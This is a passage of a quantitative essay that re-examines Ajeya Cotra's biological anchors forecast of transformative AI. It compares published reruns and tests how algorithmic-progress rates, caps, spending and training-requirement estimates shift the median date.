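Alexander's changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that they "don't really do much". In the illustrative model, which gives each anchor a bell curve, the slower hardware trend alone delays the median by about six years, and the tighter spending limits alone delay it by about seven. The new weights alone move it by three years at most.

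The faster halving time does not contribute to this result. Every anchor reaches its cap by 2058 with Cotra's halving times and by 2050 with Alexander's, so the requirements are the same in both versions by the median year of 2065.

### The forecasting tournament

In a larger exercise, Hadshar used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts forecast various risks. Three of the questions resembled Cotra's inputs: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into growth rates and entered them in Cotra's spreadsheet, leaving the anchors, their weights, the caps, the spending ceiling and the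 rate of economic growth as Cotra had set them.

| | Cotra | Aggressive | Median | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | 1.5e18 | 7e17 | 3.6e17 |
| Hardware price halving time (years) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $70 million | $35 million | $10 million |
| Spending doubling time (years) | 2.5 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Algorithmic halving time (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
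| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 32% | 20% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 71% | 60% | 31% |
| Median year | 2052 | about 2065 | about 2090 | after 2100 |

The last three columns all come from the tournament, whose forecasts for 2024 stand in for 2025.

The spreadsheet caps hardware at 1e24 FLOP per dollar, ten times the limit in the simplified calculations above, which allowed six orders of magnitude of improvement from the 2020 price. The difference doesn't affect any of the medians here, because each comes before hardware reaches either limit. But with the higher limit, the evolution anchor's median requirement would become affordable around 2078 under Cotra's best-guess inputs, instead of staying out of reach all century.

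Hadshar found that the slow growth in spending did most to delay the forecast, followed by the slow fall in hardware prices. The illustrative model agrees:

| Tournament medians entered | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2049 |
| Algorithmic halving time only | 2047 |
| Hardware price and trend only | 2056 |
| Spending level and trend only | 2069 |
| All three | 2085 |

The superforecasters' spending path starts at $35 million and does not reach $1 billion, Cotra's figure for 2025, until about 2066, or 2099 on the conservative path. Even the aggressive version gives a later median than Cotra's, although its hardware is cheaper than hers for most of the period and its algorithms improve faster. Spending must therefore account for the whole delay.

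Many forecasters took the cost of recent training runs, which they thought had stayed at around $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2024. Their hardware forecasts had a similar problem. One team reported in its summary that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data, and that many had used only an outdated Wikipedia article. Part of the difference in hardware prices arose because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra's 2022 figure allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

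*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra entered some inputs as single numbers, and the tournament supplies ranges for them. Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative versions as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval. The range seems wider than that, because each version sets hardware, spending and algorithms to their extreme values at once. If each extreme had a 5% chance and the three were independent, all three would occur together about once in 8,000 cases, so the realistic range of medians is probably narrower.

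In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, but Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth above 15% in a year, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the different definition is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The superforecasters probably rejected some part of the model that the tournament didn't ask about.

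### Why a slower halving time changed so little

The tournament's algorithmic question covered only image classification up to 2030. Forecasters who extrapolated the existing trend expected faster progress than the median. The rest expected a slowdown, for example because researchers had turned from efficiency to building very large models. Hadshar then extended the resulting halving time of 1.6 years to 2100.

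Cotra would have lengthened this halving time before applying it to a transformative task. To check whether this mattered, Hadshar multiplied it by 1.7, the estimated size of Cotra's adjustment, to get 2.72 years. The outputs did not shift significantly. Of all the published reruns, this check is the closest to a controlled experiment on algorithmic progress, because everything else stayed the same.

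The caps explain almost all of the result. The anchors reach their caps between 2036 and 2052 with a halving time of 1.6 years, and between 2043 and 2070 with one of 2.72 years. From 2070 onward the two runs have identical requirements, so the probability for 2100 and a median near 2090 cannot differ. In the illustrative model, the median is 2085 in both cases. The probability by 2050 falls from 18% to 17%, and the gap between the runs is always less than three percentage points.

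When the caps are removed, the same change in halving time becomes important, moving the median from about 2069 with a halving time of 2.72 years to about 2057 with 1.6 years. At the faster rate, removing the caps brings the median forward by 28 years. The caps matter more when spending and hardware performance grow slowly, because algorithmic progress would then be the quickest way to close the remaining gap, and the caps prevent it.

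Astral Codex Ten describes an exchange imagined by Yudkowsky in which Open Philanthropy defends the model by saying that the forecast already includes algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it, so a critic is free to enter an extremely high value. With the caps in place, the forecast indeed isn't very sensitive to the halving time. But this is little evidence about how much algorithms matter, because the caps limit how much progress any halving time can produce.

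### Reruns that gave earlier dates

Hadshar also published a personal best guess, which combined parts of both sets of inputs and gave a probability of about 53% by 2050, compared with 46% for Cotra's. It used algorithmic halving times of 1.3 to 2.3 years, depending on the anchor, which were 35% shorter than Cotra's. Hadshar based this partly on newer work by Erdil and Besiroglu, who found that the computation needed for image classification halved about every nine months, compared with the 16 months Cotra had used. Kokotajlo had also argued that progress on existing benchmarks leaves out improvements that create new abilities. Hadshar thought this effect was probably smaller than the one Cotra had corrected for, but still a reason to shorten the halving times somewhat.

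The other inputs changed too:

- Hardware started at about 6e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, some 15 times Cotra's original figure, with prices halving every 2.6 years.
- The largest training run in 2025 cost $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative and central figures.
- Spending doubled every three years.

By 2050, the cheaper hardware adds about one order of magnitude to affordable compute, and the slower spending removes less than half of that. In the illustrative model, all the changes together raise the probability by seven percentage points, the same as in Hadshar's version. Most of the increase comes from the hardware change.

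Hobbhahn's version, also from 2022, moved the date much further. He said he tried to change as few parameters as possible, and he had not set out to collect only arguments for earlier dates.

| Input or result | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 |
| Hardware price halving time (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
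| Size of model relative to brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight, lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Weight, short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight, genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight, medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Weight, long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Weight, evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 10th percentile | about 2032 | about 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |
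| 75th percentile | about 2085 | about 2052 | about 2038 |

Model size here means computation per second. Reducing it lowers the training requirement more than proportionally, because a smaller model also has fewer parameters and so needs less training data. In Cotra's formula, the requirement is proportional to F × P^0.8, where F is model size and P is the number of parameters. If P shrinks in proportion to F, the requirement is proportional to F^1.8, so cutting model size by 1.5 orders of magnitude cuts the requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude.

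The illustrative model reproduces Hobbhahn's best-guess median of 2036 when it includes all of these changes and keeps Cotra's caps. The smaller model alone moves the median from 2049 to 2040, the new weights alone move it to 2045, and the faster algorithms alone move it to 2047. His disagreement with Cotra was therefore mainly about how large a transformative model has to be.

Hobbhahn also gave a personal forecast with a median of about 2041, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions that the model leaves out. By December 2023 he had come to think that even his aggressive version was too slow.

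### Changing only the training requirement

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who regards his own work as building on Cotra's, objected that all this attention to trends missed the distribution of the 2020 training requirement, which he considers both the most subjective and the most important part of the model. He reported that replacing only this distribution with one he found reasonable gave a median of around 2030.

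In a dialogue with habryka, Kokotajlo says that his distribution for the computation required is centred a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He had earlier suggested putting about 80% of the probability within 12 orders of magnitude of the computation available in 2020, split about evenly between the first six orders and the next six. He read Cotra as putting 50% in the same range. If the probability were spread evenly within each half, his median requirement would be about 4.5 orders of magnitude below hers.

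The illustrative model supports him on the relative importance of the two inputs. A median of 2030 requires lowering every anchor by a little over six orders of magnitude if the curves keep their shape, or by less if he also puts more probability on very low requirements. Faster algorithmic progress could not produce that median under Cotra's caps. Even if every anchor had reached its cap at the start of 2025, the probability by 2030 would be only 17%, and the median would be 2047.

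Hadshar accepted that the requirement is more subjective and has more influence on the output, but replied that how much the other inputs matter depends on what one believes about the requirement. For Kokotajlo they might be negligible. For somebody who shares Cotra's distribution, the tournament's inputs delay the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Another commenter thought that those inputs would noticeably delay even Kokotajlo's forecast, because they include so little growth in spending. That seems right, since even a low requirement has to exceed what a $35 million budget can buy before the trends matter.

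Yudkowsky made the more damaging argument that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on the parameters, people may be starting from an intuition and then looking for numbers that match it. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they were still central. The reruns can't settle this dispute, because they show how far each input moves the date, which helps only people who have independent reasons for choosing their inputs.

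Epoch AI's Direct Approach model replaces the biological requirement with an estimate from scaling laws. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings give a median of 2036 and a probability of 70% by 2050. The model also uses newer data for the other inputs, so the earlier date does not measure the effect of changing the requirement alone.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

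In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. Her new probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the most important ones concerned the training requirement.

Cotra had previously imagined that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, particularly in science. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could automate the rest. A model that specialises in one field could be smaller and might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. It could also train on shorter horizons, since programming offers plenty of data and quick feedback. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added the possibility of scaling up a language model. Such a model has a horizon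 of about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor, which lowers the requirement by another 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Algorithmic progress comes fourth, as part of Cotra's broader point that her hardware and software trends should respond to investment. She thought profitable AI products would attract more research funding and AI systems might do some of the research themselves, both of which would make progress faster than her fixed halving times allowed. She gave no new halving time and did not say how many of the ten years came from this change, so nobody can calculate algorithms' share from her account. One reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years when more recent data suggested one year. Astral Codex Ten's later retrospective raises the same doubt with newer data.

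Her list also includes the steady success of larger models, unexpectedly fast progress on some benchmarks, and the nearly tenfold correction to her hardware prices. She ranked that correction last among her reasons for an earlier date, but it alone moves the illustrative model's median from 2049 to 2044. She also gave reasons for a later date, including a market downturn that had made a $1 billion training run by 2025 less likely and fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected.

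One of the updates towards later dates came from an improvement in training methods. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been training models on too little data for their size, and that correcting the balance gave better performance for the same computation. But Cotra's method fixes the size of a transformative model by comparison with the brain, so the finding meant that a model of that size would need more data, and therefore more computation, to train.

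Commenters found this odd, since a discovery that makes training more efficient ought to bring transformative AI closer. Another reader explained that the new rule calls for more computation at a fixed number of parameters but less at a fixed level of performance. Cotra defines algorithmic progress at a fixed level of performance, but her anchors specify a size and assume that the performance will follow. Some kinds of algorithmic progress can therefore raise her estimate of the computation required when they should lower it.

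### Which reruns isolate algorithmic progress

The final column below shows the illustrative model's results with Cotra's halving times restored and all the other changes kept. It measures how much the new halving times contributed to each result.

| Rerun | Changed besides the halving time | Published result | Contribution of the halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | hardware, spending, growth, weights | median about 2065 | none |
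| Tournament medians | hardware, spending | median about 2090 | none |
| Hadshar's best guess | hardware, spending | 53% by 2050 | about 2 points |
| Hobbhahn's best guess | hardware, model size, weights | median about 2036 | about 2 years |

Only the tournament check with a halving time of 2.72 years changes the speed of algorithmic progress alone, and Kokotajlo's version changes only the training requirement. The four reruns in the table and Cotra's own revision each change several inputs at once. A reader who attributed these results to algorithmic progress alone could conclude from Alexander's and the tournament's that faster algorithms lead to later dates, and from Hobbhahn's that they bring the date forward by 16 years.

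None of these published sets of inputs includes a different cap. They test how quickly researchers might use up the two to five orders of magnitude of improvement that Cotra allowed, but not her more doubtful assumption that no further improvement will follow.

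## What growth since 2020 says about the algorithmic assumption

In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with several years of data. He concluded that she had predicted the AI boom remarkably well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. He thought that correcting this one parameter would have brought her median very close to present expectations, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

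Transformative AI has not arrived, so this comparison is between one forecast and others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

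### Expected and observed growth

Alexander's comparison uses effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by gains in efficiency. He took the figures from a 2025 review in which John Crox compared earlier forecasts with data from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Earlier forecasts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
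| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute and physical compute for the rest.

The 1.3-fold figure represents Cotra fairly, since her halving times amount to between 1.2-fold and 1.4-fold a year. The figure for physical compute represents her less well, because her spending and hardware paths together give roughly fivefold growth a year until 2025 and only 1.9-fold after that. If compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year beyond 2025, she would underestimate its growth by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year. That is nearly as much as she would underestimate algorithmic progress for the medium-horizon anchor, which is 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. However, compute growth that fast would reach her spending ceiling around the end of 2030.

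Alexander blames the algorithmic error on Cotra's reliance on the AlexNet study. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. He argues that researchers had already found most of the savings on an easy task like AlexNet's, while frontier work still had plenty of room to improve.

### Where the 2030 date comes from

Alexander's main evidence that better inputs would have corrected the forecast is that Crox's updated model gives a date of 2030. That model is Tom Davidson's, published in 2023, rather than Cotra's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model takes its training requirement from the same method as biological anchors. The model then adds feedback from AI to research.

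Davidson assumes that AI able to perform every task in the economy would require 1e36 FLOP with 2022 methods. Less capable systems automate part of the work first. In his central case, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. In the model, the partly automated economy invests more in AI, and AI systems do some of the hardware and software research themselves, so effective compute grows faster as full automation approaches. Each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

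According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox, who uses 2040 as the original date, changed two things:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The first change raised growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency. For the second, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that training them had taken about 1e27 effective FLOP. Crox then applied Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, which gave a new requirement of 2e32 FLOP, 3.7 orders of magnitude lower than before. The 2030 date is the average across Crox's scenarios, some of which also let growth slow.

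Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone gave 2034. The lower requirement moved the date further than they did. Even the 2034 date depends on faster growth in compute and on feedback that Cotra's model lacks. Crox's exercise therefore cannot isolate the effect of faster algorithms on Cotra's forecast.

### Faster progress, with and without the caps

In Cotra's model, threefold algorithmic progress a year reaches a cap of two orders of magnitude in 4.2 years and a cap of three in 6.3. If progress has run at that rate since 2020, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors reached their caps in 2024, and the genome and medium-horizon anchors reached theirs in 2026. Anyone who accepts the observed rate and expects progress to continue has to raise the caps as well.

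The table below shows how each change affects the crossing years. It uses the same simplified calculation as before, with all trends starting in 2025.

| Anchor | Cotra's inputs | Caps removed | Threefold a year, caps kept | Threefold a year, no caps | Algorithmic progress by then (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2029 | 2027 | 2027 | 0.9 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2037 | 2037 | 2034 | 2031 | 2.8 |
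| Genome | 2044 | 2044 | 2039 | 2034 | 4.4 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2044 | 2044 | 2043 | 2036 | 5.0 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2062 | 2057 | 2062 | 2040 | 7.3 |
| Evolution | not this century | 2067 | not this century | 2045 | 9.4 |

The last column gives the progress needed when both changes apply. Together they bring every anchor within reach by 2045 and narrow the range of crossing years to 18 years. Alexander argues that it hardly matters whether a transformative model has to plan over seconds, hours or years, because faster algorithms outweigh such differences. That reasonably describes the last set of dates, in which the short- and long-horizon anchors cross nine years apart, compared with 25 years apart under Cotra's own inputs.

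The evolution anchor's date requires 9.4 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in 20 years, which would use up most of the roughly 12 that Forethought considers physically possible. The medium-horizon anchor requires only five orders of magnitude.

We can use the illustrative model again to estimate the overall median. The starting date now matters, because threefold progress a year from 2020 to 2025 would already have lowered every requirement by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

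| Inputs | Median, progress from 2025 | Median, progress from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2049 | 2048 |
| Threefold a year, caps kept | 2047 | 2047 |
| Cotra's halving times, no caps | 2047 | 2045 |
| Threefold a year, no caps | 2036 | 2033 |
| Threefold a year, caps kept, faster compute | 2047 | 2047 |
| Threefold a year, no caps, faster compute | 2035 | 2031 |

"Faster compute" means growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2025 until spending reaches 1% of GDP.

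Correcting only the speed of algorithmic progress moves the median by one or two years, so Alexander's conclusion is wrong for the model as Cotra built it. The conclusion is nearly right if "algorithmic progress" includes the caps. Without the caps, the threefold rate gives a median of 2033 when counted from 2020, and adding faster compute gives 2031. Neither result assumes that AI speeds up research or that the training requirement is lower.

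This can happen even if the caps are raised rather than removed. With threefold progress from 2025, raising every cap by one order of magnitude gives a median of 2041, and raising every cap by two gives 2038.

Removing the caps also changes the later probabilities much more than the early ones:

| Probability by | Cotra's inputs | Threefold a year, caps kept | Threefold a year, no caps |
|---|---|---|---|
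| 2030 | 8% | 15% | 16% |
| 2036 | 19% | 29% | 48% |
| 2050 | 52% | 54% | 88% |
| 2100 | 76% | 76% | 90% |

By 2050 the uncapped forecast has almost reached its 90% limit, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the probability Cotra set aside for requirements larger than any anchor.

If a forecaster counts threefold progress from 2020, about 17% of the forecast's probability would already have been within reach by December 2026, most of it from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Since transformative AI has not arrived, the same evidence that makes the forecast earlier also counts against the smallest anchors. The forecaster should therefore discard that 17%, which moves the median from 2033 to 2035.

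### How fast algorithms have improved

These dates all depend on whether threefold a year is the right rate. The best-known source for that figure is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI, including a second study by Ho and colleagues from 2025 and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker from the same year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster rates, using models from 2023 to 2025.

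| Source | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16- to 60-fold | – |
| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

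The last interval is an 80% range, and Ho jokes that it might change with what he had for breakfast.

The two main methods of measuring algorithmic progress both have serious weaknesses. One tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a fixed level of capability. Because there are few models at each level, a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply an improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year. The other method fits a statistical model relating compute, capability and time. Ho's 2024 study, which used this method, assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

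Most of the estimates also miss much of the improvement from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning system, because developers publish little about the compute it uses. Ho's guess of tenfold includes post-training, which is one reason it exceeds the estimate from 2024. But the estimates could overstate progress if developers tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work.

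In the illustrative model, the rate matters a great deal once the caps are gone:

| Gain per year, from 2025 | Median, caps kept | Median, no caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2050 | 2049 |
| 2-fold | 2047 | 2040 |
| 3-fold | 2047 | 2036 |
| 10-fold | 2047 | 2032 |
| 50-fold | 2047 | 2029 |

Ho's 80% range alone covers 11 years of medians. With the caps in place, the same range makes no difference.

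### What a threefold gain measures

The faster estimates mostly describe catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reach a level that an earlier model had already reached. Cotra's forecast depends on the fall in compute needed to reach a level that no model has reached yet, and the two can differ widely.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the clearest case. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, but it needed a trained BERT to learn from. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let anyone reach higher ones with the same compute. Distillation therefore can't produce the first transformative model, because there would be no larger model for it to learn from.

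Better data is harder to classify. Ho thinks it accounts for much of the measured progress, because developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered, expert-written and synthetic text, and spend billions of dollars on it. In Cotra's model, any improvement that lowers the compute needed for a given performance counts as algorithmic progress, so better data counts if it would help to train a transformative model. Text that mainly prepares models for benchmark questions might not count.

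*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to separate these sources. It estimates that better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, excluding the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. That is about 30% a year, almost exactly what Cotra assumed.

The post checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. The post suggests one way to divide it:

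- cheaper hardware: 6-fold
- better learning algorithms: 5-fold
- software tuned to the hardware: 2.5-fold
- better data: 8-fold

On this split, the three software factors multiply to 100, or 1.9-fold a year. Leaving out data lowers the rate to 1.4-fold a year. The split is a rough guess by someone who admits having no experience of training language models, but the 600-fold total is real, and it limits how fast software can have improved for a model of that size. It does not limit progress at the frontier, where gains may be larger.

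Annual gains also may not multiply over many years. One commenter compared this to a farm that grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, without growing a thousand times more fruit. If some improvements help only the models of their own period, multiplying threefold gains for 15 years, as the long-horizon date of 2040 requires, overstates the total.

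### Gains that depend on scale

In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech offered an explanation for how measured progress could be so fast when researchers had discovered relatively little. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network, grew with the amount of computation. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same performance at 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3e16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and the 2022 correction.

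Ho finds this persuasive but far from conclusive, since the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP and the headline figure extrapolates to five orders of magnitude more compute. Capabilities also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. However, two consequences for Cotra's model seem clear enough.

Cotra measures algorithmic progress against a baseline of 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer, introduced in 2017. A model trained in 2026 benefits more from the Transformer because it is larger, but a 2020 design scaled up to the same size would benefit just as much. Counting this larger benefit as new algorithmic progress, and then multiplying it by the growth in compute, partly counts the same improvement twice.

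The second is that algorithmic progress would slow down along with compute. A University of Chicago team, whose work Epoch AI summarized, found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. In Cotra's model, growth in compute slows after 2025 and again when spending reaches its ceiling, so a constant threefold rate of algorithmic progress through the 2040s may be too fast even if it is correct today.

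Observed efficiency has grown 3.0-fold a year and compute 3.6-fold, which is about 0.86 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress for every order of magnitude of physical compute. If that ratio is fixed, efficiency would grow only 1.7-fold a year on Cotra's compute path after 2025. Without caps, the illustrative median would then be 2042, about halfway between her result and the one with constant threefold annual progress. This calculation assumes that all algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

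### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

The newest data come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a raw language model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

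Loss falls when developers use more compute, more or better data, or more efficient methods. A list of losses by release date doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that algorithmic progress sped up sevenfold. To isolate the effect of better methods, a researcher would also need to know how much compute each model used and how much the methods of 2022 would have needed to reach the same loss.

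gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model it released around March 2026, codenamed Spud, combined two years of accumulated research, and OpenAI could then quickly apply the extra computing power it had built up in the meantime. On this account, some of the sudden fall belongs to earlier years. If nine months of the fast decline are averaged with the two slow years before them, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate.

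There is some support for a larger role for efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from getting more out of each unit of compute. The employee's judgement covers more than pretraining and includes no breakdown.

Pretraining loss also leaves out a major kind of progress. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI data showing that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

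Broader measures of capability accelerated at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four metrics by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. Two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news report on a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

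For Cotra's model, the loss data are therefore better evidence against an early levelling off than for any particular halving time. Progress in pretraining was still continuing in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist expects that AI systems could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Davidson modelled this kind of feedback, which Cotra's fixed trends leave out.

### Whether the anchors were the real error

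Some of Alexander's readers thought he had blamed the wrong input. One critic argued that the hard part was estimating the compute needed for transformative AI, that Cotra got this seriously wrong, and that later forecasters improved on her by discarding the anchors, as Kokotajlo did in his rerun. The critic thought that averaging several hypotheses helps only if the process that produced them was sound, and that an anchor dominated by the nervous systems of tiny worms should have been a warning about the others.

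Alexander anticipates this objection and replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate. This is true of the median, but it doesn't answer the objection, because all the neural network anchors share the same estimate of how large a transformative model must be. If that estimate is too high, all of these anchors are too high, and their errors don't cancel.

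Growth rates cannot show whether the mistake was in Cotra's algorithmic inputs, the anchors, or both, because the forecast depends only on the ratio of required to affordable compute. If we keep all of Cotra's algorithmic inputs and lower every anchor by 3.7 orders of magnitude, the reduction Crox made to Davidson's requirement, the illustrative median is 2037. Threefold progress without caps gives almost the same date, 2036. Either correction accounts for most of the difference between Cotra's date and current forecasts, so agreement with those forecasts is no evidence that the algorithmic inputs were the only mistake.

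The two corrections give different probabilities for other dates. Lower anchors give 29% by 2030 and 77% by 2050, while faster progress without caps gives 16% and 88%. The corrections also rest on different evidence. Several groups have measured algorithmic progress, though imperfectly, and all their central estimates exceed Cotra's figure. Crox's lower requirement depends on two equally uncertain guesses: what share of research the AI systems of 2024 could automate, and how much more compute full automation takes.

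### Whether the inputs followed the answer

Another reader questioned whether any single parameter had ruined the forecast. They suggested that social pressure may have already fixed a respectable date around 2050, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep that date. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning rather than deliberate deception. As evidence, they noted that Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the same direction as general opinion, although she attributed it mainly to further thought and discussion rather than to new events. They conceded that the revision came before the release of ChatGPT, which caused the largest change in opinion, and that the suspicion is hard to disprove.

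Alexander answered that Cotra had little choice about this input because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. Even if she had adjusted its result in the other direction, he said, her date would still have been far too late.

The illustrative model largely supports his view on the halving time. The study's trend of one halving every 16 months, without Cotra's adjustment, gives a median of 2047 with her caps and 2042 without them, so an honest reading of the study would not have led her to 2030.

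But the defence does not apply to the caps, which did not come from any study. Her 2022 revision, which changed several other inputs, shows that a reasonable version of the model could have produced an earlier date. None of this is evidence that she chose the caps to reach 2050, but the part of the algorithmic assumption that most influenced the date was also the part that the data constrained least.
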